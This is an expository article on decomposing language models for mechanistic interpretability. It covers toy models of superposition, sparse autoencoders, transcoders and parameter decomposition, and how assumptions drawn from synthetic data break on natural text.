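# Decomposing whole language models trained on natural text: what changes from toy models

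## What does it mean to decompose a language model, and what does a toy model offer?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs its task well. Nobody writes the resulting program, and it cannot be read directly from the weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared the researcher's job to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. They hoped that success would let researchers explain safety problems in existing models and help them anticipate those in later ones.

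Decomposing a language model usually means splitting it into simpler pieces and describing what each one does. Researchers have tested many of their methods on toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data whose structure the experimenter chose and therefore knows. With a language model trained on natural text, meaning ordinary human writing and code, researchers don't know in advance what the model should contain, and methods that worked on toy models have run into several difficulties.

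### The working parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. One small example is the model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and then decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It has four layers, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and about 67 million weights.

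An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, which exists separately at each position in the text. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers. They also point out that its coordinates are arbitrary. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the 17th of the 768 numbers to mean anything by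 itself.

Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP block. The four-layer model has six attention heads per layer, working in parallel, and each head uses four matrices. The query matrix W_Q produces a vector at the current position, and the key matrix W_K produces one at every position up to and including the current one. The dot products between the query and the keys, after a softmax, determine how much the head takes from each position. The value matrix W_V extracts the information to be moved, and the output matrix W_O adds it to the stream at the current position. The product of W_Q and W_K therefore determines where a head takes information from, and the product of W_O and W_V determines what it moves.

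The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 intermediate units, called neurons. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron separately, and another matrix maps the result back to 768 numbers. In the simplest version, the nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the function acts on one neuron at a time, replacing the neurons with rotated combinations of them would generally change what the block computes, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

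With four attention matrices and two MLP matrices in each of four layers, the model has 24 weight matrices besides the embedding and unembedding.

### Taking the model apart

A transformer with no layers shows what a finished explanation might look like. It only multiplies the embedding by the unembedding, which produces a table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next token. In this table, one can see that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". Elhage and colleagues extended this approach to small transformers with attention but no MLP blocks, but had much less success with MLPs.

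A network's built-in parts, such as its neurons, are seldom the parts a person would choose to describe it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Decomposing a model means rewriting it, or the activations that pass through it, in terms of other parts. There may be very many of these parts, but only a few should matter on any one input, each should have a role that a person can state, and together they should reproduce what the network does. Having only a few parts matter at a time makes the description usable, because the number of internal states a network could be in grows exponentially with its size and nobody can survey them all.

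One possible explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, so it has to spread each property over several of them. Researchers still dispute whether this explains most polysemantic neurons, but the idea has shaped nearly every method since 2022, and a toy model demonstrated it most clearly.

### The toy model of superposition

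In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the fact that a token refers to Martin Luther King. They modelled each feature as a direction in the space of activations. (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.) Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so the researchers used invented ones.

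Each artificial input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h = Wx of only m numbers, where m is less than n. Column i of W is then the direction that stands for feature i. To recover the input, the network applies the same matrix transposed, adds a bias b and passes the result through a ReLU:

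x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared error between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. The network could devote its single number to one feature and drop the other. It could also set W = [1, −1], so that the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, with the features pointing in opposite directions along one line. With the bias at zero, this happens:

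| Input (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | (0.2, 0) |

When only one feature is present, the other receives a spurious negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is perfect. When both are present, they cancel and the output is badly wrong. This happens less often as sparsity S, the probability that a feature is absent, increases. At S = 0.9, both features are present in one input out of a hundred. For equally important features and zero bias, the expected loss is (1 − S)²/3 if the features share a dimension and (1 − S)/3 if one is dropped. At S = 0.9, these losses are 0.0033 and 0.033, so sharing reduces the loss by a factor of ten.

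The same trade governs larger cases. For inputs in which exactly one feature is present, at full strength, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into two sums:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the interference, which grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, every overlap adds to the loss, whether positive or negative, and representing more features than the network has dimensions never lowers the loss. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss here, and a negative bias can cancel small positive ones.

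Elhage and colleagues found this in trained networks. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and discarded the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The changes between ignoring a feature, storing it in shared space and giving it its own dimension were abrupt, like phase changes in physics. Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for features to share, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

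These results led to the conjecture that real networks, including language models, behave like noisy simulations of much larger and sparser networks. This had been demonstrated only in small ReLU networks, and the 2022 paper said it was very unclear what would carry over.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) offers a second reading of the model, treating WᵀW as a small circuit that connects every feature to itself and to every other feature. The diagonal entries usefully copy each feature to itself. The off-diagonal entries, which the paper calls interference weights, are by-products of fitting the features into fewer dimensions than there are features.

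### Splitting activations and splitting weights

Dictionary methods try to recover the long, sparse list of features that a network may have packed into a short, dense vector. They train a second network with many more units than the vector has dimensions, and the training encourages most of those units to stay at zero.

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations at one point in the model and reconstructs them. In Bricken and colleagues' version, the encoder computes feature activations f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), and the decoder rebuilds the input x as b_d plus a sum of feature directions, each weighted by its feature's activation. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation samples from an MLP layer with 512 neurons.

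Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations at one point, but not how the network computes later activations from them. That computation is hard to trace through an MLP, because a feature before the MLP influences a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To get around this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained per-layer transcoders. A per-layer transcoder has the same shape as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes in an MLP block's input and reconstructs the block's output, so it stands in for the block's computation. The language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains. Training uses up to billions of tokens, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used transcoders with 163,840 features each.

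Transcoders make the connections between features readable. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one equals the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later feature detects. This dot product is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues applied the same method to the embedding matrix. Without running any text through the model, they computed how strongly every token in the vocabulary would excite one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Fragments such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski" scored highest, which suggests that the feature responds to Polish surnames.

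*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and helps reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer 5, for example, is a sum over features from layers 1 to 5. Language models often repeat and strengthen a signal over several layers. On a prompt about capitals, per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The resulting diagrams are shorter, but they may describe a route that the original network does not take.

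All of these methods fit new functions to the activations, whereas parameter decomposition starts from the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, or subcomponents, plus a small correction term that makes the sum exact. Each piece is the product of one output vector and one input vector, so it detects a single direction and writes a single direction. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. In the pentagon model, the compressing matrix has only two rows but splits naturally into five pieces, one for each feature. When only one feature is present in the input, four of the five pieces output zero. The method applies to attention matrices as well as MLP matrices, while transcoders replace only the MLPs.

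| Method | What it takes in | What it reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point | The same activations |
| Per-layer transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Parameter decomposition | The weight matrices | The same matrices, as a sum of rank-one pieces |

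### How to measure a decomposition

A decomposition should be short and accurate, but making it shorter tends to make it less accurate. The standard measure of shortness is L0, the number of parts active on one input, usually averaged over token positions. The parameter decomposition of Bushnaq and colleagues has an L0 of 205 at each position, out of 9,972 subcomponents in use. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model has an L0 of 88, out of 10 million features. These figures are not directly comparable, because a cross-layer feature can write to many layers while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix.

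For accuracy at the level of activations, researchers use explained variance:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

Activations matter only through their effect on predictions, so most studies also measure cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and must guess among three otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8 nats. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between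 two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. The neuron that responds to two unrelated situations therefore gives a lower loss, even though nothing here is in superposition. The four-layer model has a loss of 2.71 nats, the same as if it always gave the right token a probability of about one in fifteen. Dunefsky and colleagues tested a transcoder by putting it in place of the MLP it imitates and measuring how much the loss rose.

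KL divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original's, regardless of which token actually comes next in the text. If the original gives each possible next token a probability p and the altered model gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL divergence can therefore detect changes that cross-entropy misses. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the altered model gives them 0.4 and 0.6, and each token in fact follows half the time. Both models have the same cross-entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 0.08 nats.

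### What the toy model supplies

None of these measures shows whether the parts are the right ones. Checking that requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the correct parts, which experimenters have for a toy model because they chose its parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 invented features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four current designs of sparse autoencoder on the resulting data. Three of the designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which would seem reasonable on a language model. Yet one of those three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features, a failure that could be detected only with the list of true features.

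*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar test on a toy model that computes known Boolean functions. The test showed that cross-layer transcoders can misrepresent a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same outputs, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

A toy model also lets the experimenter set the statistics of the data and so find out which of them a method depends on. For example, the experimenter can control how common each feature is, which nobody can do with natural text. In the Korznikov test, the fourth autoencoder design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but 43% when some were far rarer than others, as they are in real activations.

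Size is another difference. The compressing matrix of the pentagon model has ten entries, and a correct decomposition can reproduce the network almost exactly, so any remaining error points to a flaw in the method. This test doesn't work for language models. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and no one knows how much of that is noise and how much is mechanism that the dictionary missed.

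### From a toy task to a frontier model

Several steps lie between the toy model and a commercial model. The nearest to the toy is a one-layer transformer trained on text. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of writing and code, and called this kind of network "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". Even at this step, researchers no longer have a list of the true features. The four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, also trained on part of the Pile, adds computations that run through several layers. GPT-2 small, with roughly 120 million weights, is about twice the size of that four-layer model. Dunefsky and colleagues studied GPT-2 small and then models with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights. The autoencoder study of Korznikov and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, open models with billions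 of weights, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used Gemma-3-27B.

These studies differ in how much of the model they decompose, as well as in the model's size. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single layer, such as the 12th of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The Gemma-3-27B study used autoencoders at every layer but analysed each layer through its own dictionary. Even a full set of single-layer descriptions does not describe the whole model. When a researcher replaces only one layer, that layer receives the same input as in the original model, and its error enters the computation once. When every layer runs in its decomposed form, each layer after the first receives input that earlier layers have already distorted, of a kind its dictionary may not have been trained on, and the errors can compound.

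Far fewer studies attempt to decompose the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku together but kept the original attention blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues jointly decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of their model, leaving out only the embedding and unembedding, but their model was small, with 67 million weights.

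## Which assumptions of toy models does natural text break?

Sparse autoencoders worked on toy data before they worked well on a language model. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes both attempts. For the toy data, the researchers drew twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions, made some features more common than others, and made some tend to occur together. A simple autoencoder recovered the directions almost exactly when its sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using other directions.

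Conjecture needed signs of success for a language model that did not depend on knowing the true features, and found two candidates in toy data. Dead units, which never fire, appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too strong. Two dictionaries of different sizes agreed best when the smaller one had as many units as there were true features. Neither sign appeared clearly on a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia. No unit died even in the largest dictionary, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. Conjecture listed seven possible reasons, including dictionaries that were too small, training that was too short, noise in the activations, and toy data with too little superposition or too narrow a range of frequencies.

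In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge repeated the comparison in *Minor sparse coding update*. Their toy data now had eight features per dimension, with frequencies that fell off as a power law, and their language model's residual stream had 16 dimensions instead of 256. The toy and language-model results looked much more alike, but because the researchers had changed both the data and the model, it is unclear which change mattered. One of them later wrote that the original autoencoders had probably been undertrained, which would mean that part of the earlier difference had nothing to do with natural text. Later studies have varied the assumptions of toy data more systematically.

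### Some features are far rarer than others

Korznikov and colleagues isolate the effect of frequency in a synthetic test with 3,200 invented features in 100 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction of length 1 and fires independently of the rest, and all features draw their strengths from the same distribution. The researchers gave every autoencoder 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20. Both settings match the true values, which is more help than anyone could give with a language model. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between a true feature and the nearest learned direction, where 1 means a perfect match, and looked for similarities above 0.8.

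The four designs differ in how they keep most units at zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest units on each input. BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch of inputs, so one input can use more units than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and sets activations below it to zero. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of units, and each group must reconstruct the input on its own, which pushes general features into the smallest group.

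When every feature fired with the same probability, 0.00625, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the other three designs recovered almost none. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's strict limit, which makes training less likely to settle on alternative directions. They then drew each feature's probability log-uniformly between 10^−5.5 and 10^−1.2, so the exponent was equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The most common features fired about once in 16 inputs and the rarest about once in 316,000, while the average number active per input stayed near 20. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs.

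Some arithmetic explains how so many features can go missing without a visible loss of accuracy. The exponents cover a range of 4.3, so the rarest fraction q of the features accounts for this share of all activations:

(10^(4.3q) − 1) / (10^4.3 − 1)

For the rarer half, q is 0.5 and the share is about 140 / 19,952, or 0.7%. The same formula gives the share that belongs to the commonest features:

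| Commonest features | Share of all activations |
|---|---|
| 7% | 50% |
| 9% | 59% |
| 43% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 99.3% |

Since all features have the same length and the same typical strength, a feature's share of the variance is close to its share of the activations. An autoencoder that left out the rarer half of the features would therefore lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. The 57% of features that TopK failed to find account for about 1.4% of activations, but its reconstruction misses 29% of the variance, so most of that error must have other causes. Nobody could detect the missing features from the total error.

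Sparse autoencoders also learn rare features more slowly. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the average update to an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature fires. In the synthetic test, the most common feature fires about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. The paper proposes a training rule that divides out this effect of frequency. A shortage of examples need not be the problem, since the rarest of these features would fire about 25,000 times in a sample of 8 billion activations, the number that Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model.

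A rare feature can strongly affect the model's prediction on the few tokens where it fires. The reconstruction loss does not measure this effect, because it depends only on how often and how strongly a feature contributes to the activations.

Heavy-tailed frequencies explain only part of the failure. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka did even worse when all features were equally common, so they can evidently reconstruct activations from wrong directions even when no feature is rarer than the others. The test also has an unusually high number of active features, one for every five dimensions. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where autoencoders with partly random weights stayed competitive with fully trained ones for TopK as well as for the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artifact of the simplified setting.

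### Features occur together

The features in that test fire independently, but those of natural text often form hierarchies, in which a child feature occurs only when its parent does. For example, "starts with S" is the parent of "short", because the word "short" always starts with S.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy model to show what happens to a sparse autoencoder when one feature fires only if another does. The model has four features at right angles to one another in 50 dimensions, so there is no superposition. Feature 0 fires on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When the features fired independently, an autoencoder with four units learned all four perfectly. The researchers then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, still on 5% of inputs. The unit for feature 1 now output both features' directions, and the unit for feature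 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained feature 0. The researchers call this feature absorption.

The sparsity penalty causes the autoencoder to represent two features with a single unit when feature 1 appears only alongside feature 2. Suppose the features are orthogonal, both are present at strength 1, and every unit writes a direction of length 1. Two separate units must each fire at 1, for a total activation of 2. A single unit whose direction lies halfway between the two features produces the same output by firing at √2, or about 1.41. This lowers both the total activation and the number of active units (L0). Since feature 1 never appears alone, the autoencoder doesn't need a separate unit for it.

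The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers checked the autoencoder against linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, here to read a token's first letter from the activations. One unit in a layer 3 autoencoder seems to mean "starts with S" and fires on most such tokens, but not on "short". Another unit, which responds to "short" and its variants, fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the first unit's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing this unit had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short", but removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had subtracted its overlap with the probe direction.

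Someone who looked only at the tokens on which the main unit fires would accept the label "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. This matters for anyone who wants a unit to flag every instance of a behavior such as deception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly released ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases in which the main unit does not fire at all and a single other unit dominates.

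Absorption affects common features too. *C²R* (2026), which tests a training penalty meant to reduce absorption, compares absorption rates across the 26 first letters. Rare letters such as Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, comparable to or lower than those of common letters such as S and C. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the toy model, in which the most common of the four features was the one with the gap.

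### Weak features are hard to tell from interference

In the simplest toy models a feature is either absent or clearly present. Features in a language model can also be faintly present, and superposition makes faint signals ambiguous. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a large synthetic data set, has features with typical strengths between 4 and 5, and the average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. If the neighbour fires at strength 5 and the overlap is positive, it adds about 0.75 to the reading along the first feature's direction, even when that feature is absent. This is larger than a genuine signal of 0.5, so a unit with a threshold low enough to detect that signal also fires when only the neighbour is present.

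When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made firing strengths more variable, every design learned more accurate feature directions but became worse at detecting when each feature was present. They suggest that high variance makes directions stand out, while the weakest firings become hard to distinguish from interference. When more units were allowed to be active, the designs caught more of the true firings but also produced more false ones.

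The activations did contain the information. The researchers scored each unit as a detector with F1, which combines the share of true firings the unit catches with the share of its own firings that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. In a language model, a researcher can train such a probe only for a feature they have already thought of and can label.

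### Nobody knows how many features there are

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders with exactly one unit per feature. For a language model, the right number of units is unknown and may be very large. Researchers at Conjecture found weak evidence for more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream, though one of them later regretted publishing a figure that readers took too seriously. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to be equally crowded. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

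A dictionary with fewer units than there are features leaves some features out. If the features are correlated, its units also merge parts of several features, as Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging*. The reconstruction loss causes this merging, whereas the sparsity penalty causes absorption. For example, suppose features A and B are at right angles, both have strength 1, and B is present in half of the inputs that contain A. The dictionary has a single unit, which fires at strength 1 whenever A is present. If the unit writes A alone, the squared error averages 0.5. If it writes A plus half of B, the error is always 0.25, which is lower even though no input contains B at half strength.

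In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature still recovers the most prevalent ones, and that larger dictionaries add rarer ones. The proof assumes that a model's representations are sums of a few directions from a fixed set, and it requires suitable sparsity and data. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 units had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 units.

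This is compatible with hedging if matches can be inexact. In the illustration above, the mixed direction has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with A, so it would count as a match at a threshold of 0.8 even though it also contains a good deal of B.

The two lines of work differ more sharply over how dictionary size affects parent features. In Gemma-2-2B, absorption was more frequent in dictionaries of about 65,000 units than in those of about 16,000. Peng and colleagues found that some parent features faded as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes. For the three hierarchies they examined, recovery at every level was best at 65,000 or 131,000 units. Their models produce embeddings rather than next-token predictions, and their theory requires the right sparsity, so it is uncertain whether a large enough dictionary would undo absorption in an ordinary language model. Even if it did,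 any dictionary of limited size would still lack the rarest features.

### A narrow sample of text hides other circuits

A toy model is usually tested on the artificial data it was trained on, which covers everything the model was trained to do. Nobody can examine a language model this completely, so researchers often choose a narrow task, such as arithmetic or completing one type of sentence, and look for the circuit, the group of components that together perform the task.

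Superposition makes it risky to study a model on only some of its inputs, because other circuits may use the same weights. Take the stored number h = x₁ − x₂ from the smallest toy model of superposition. A researcher who used only inputs in which x₂ was zero would conclude that h measures x₁. Any further test on such inputs, including removing h and watching the output change, would support this conclusion, even though it is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

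The polysemantic neuron that Bricken and colleagues described would be misleading in the same way. It responds to HTTP requests and Korean text, among other things, but in a study confined to web server logs it would look like a dedicated detector of HTTP requests. Switching it off to change how the model handles those requests would also affect how it handles Korean. A circuit can contain many components like this, and most of what they do may be unrelated to the chosen task.

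A toy model trained only on the narrow task can be safer to study than a narrow slice of a language model, because the toy has no unrelated circuits to overlook. An explanation that fits all of the toy's data is therefore more likely to be true of that network, though a language model may perform the task differently. Studying the slice addresses the language model directly, but the resulting explanation may be wrong.

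The choice of text also affects which features a dictionary contains. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on five different collections of text and found that any two dictionaries shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. Their theoretical explanation is that a feature common in one collection may be too rare in another for the dictionary to include it.

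Even a broad sample of ordinary text leaves out some of the situations people most want explained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that much of the original motivation for interpretability was to explain and anticipate harmful behavior in unexpected situations. The post proposes testing interpretability methods on nonsense text, novel patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

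### Richer toy data

Many of these difficulties come from the statistics of the data, and an experimenter can build such statistics into a toy model. *SynthSAEBench* does this on a large scale. The probabilities of its features follow a Zipf distribution, falling as a power of rank from 0.4 to 0.0005. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A child feature can fire only when its parent does, and siblings never fire together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Features in different trees are also correlated. About 34 features are active at a time, or one for every 23 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with only 4,096 units, so that the dictionary is too small to represent every feature, as they expect it to be for a language model.

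Several known problems of language-model autoencoders reappeared. Matryoshka autoencoders found the best features but reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which select their active units one at a time, reconstructed the data best but found poor features. None of the autoencoders detected features as well as the linear probes.

The experimenters could then look for causes by changing one property at a time. They kept the same features and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the features were more crowded, and matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, evidently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction.

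Autoencoders fail in *SynthSAEBench* even though every feature there is a direction by construction. The common explanation for their failures on language models, that the models' features are not really directions, therefore cannot apply here. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the autoencoders and their training are partly at fault, and the result is good evidence for this. It does not show that all features of language models are directions, and the researchers acknowledge that some may not be.

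Synthetic data can also test the measures that researchers apply to real models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model autoencoders, partly by checking its scores against known features. The audit used 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench*, three deliberately damaged ones, and a perfect one built from the true features. Two SAEBench measures failed several of the checks at their usual settings, and Chanin advises against using them.

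Making synthetic data realistic still involves guesswork, because nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go. Real networks may also have properties that no one has thought to simulate. The most common feature in *SynthSAEBench* is 800 times as frequent as the rarest, while the ratio in the heavy-tailed test of Korznikov and colleagues is about 20,000.

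Results can also depend on how the experimenters train and score the autoencoders. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. Matryoshka had performed best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but those did not include TopK. The two teams also used different training settings and measures of recovery. Both found that good reconstruction can accompany poor recovery of the true features, but their results do not consistently favor one design for use on a language model.

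## How did parameter decomposition have to change to work on text?

The difficulties described so far come mainly from fitting dictionaries to activations. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead, and it had different problems moving from toy models to text. The earliest version, published in January 2025, needed so much memory and such careful tuning that its developers considered it suitable only for toy models. Sixteen months later, after two redesigns, several of the same researchers decomposed a small language model.

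All these versions start from the idea that a network doesn't need everything it has learned on every input. A language model's weights may store the fact that Paris is the capital of France, an example from *Paper Summary* (2026) by Goodfire, the interpretability company that led the language-model work. On a prompt where this fact is irrelevant, removing it from the weights should leave the output unchanged. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for a set of parts that add up to the original weights, such that most of the parts can be removed on any one input without changing the output.

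### Components as large as the network

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD represents all N weights of a network as a single list and splits that list into a sum of components, each also a list of N numbers. A component can therefore combine weights from several layers, which matters if the network spreads a single mechanism across them.

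The training had three losses. A faithfulness loss kept the sum of the components close to the original weights. A minimality loss required a few components to reproduce the output on each input. Removing every possible combination of components to find which ones an input needs would take far too many runs of the network, so the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each component affected the output (its attribution). They kept the components with the highest attributions, an average of k per input, ran the network with only these, and trained them to match the original output. A simplicity loss penalized components that used many independent directions or many layers. Without a penalty like this, the whole network could count as one component that is always active.

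Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models. In the pentagon model, singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, could find at most two components because the compressing matrix has only two rows. APD found five, one for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short.

Another toy model had to compute 100 functions of the form y = x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. The researchers tested its components by removing half of them at random. The output usually changed little if they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply if they removed them. Some components also carried part of a second function, which was more common in the third toy model, where the 50 neurons were divided between two layers.

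APD was impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network. If the number of components grows in proportion to the network's size, total memory grows with the square of that size. The results also depended heavily on k, the number of components to keep. An experimenter can estimate k for a toy model, whose inputs contain a known number of features, but nobody knows how many mechanisms a language model uses on a sentence.

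### Rank-one pieces and learned importances

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems five months later. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Here V_c is the direction that subcomponent c detects and U_c is the direction it writes. For a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix, each subcomponent takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store, instead of about 2.4 million. The later language-model decomposition allowed 38,912 subcomponents for 28 million weights, or about 121 million numbers in total. The same number of APD components would have taken about 1.1 trillion.

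SPD also replaces attributions and the choice of k with a learned prediction. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1. At 0, it should be possible to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output, and at 1 the subcomponent has to stay. Training tests these predictions by drawing a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplying the subcomponent by a mask:

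m = g + (1 − g)r

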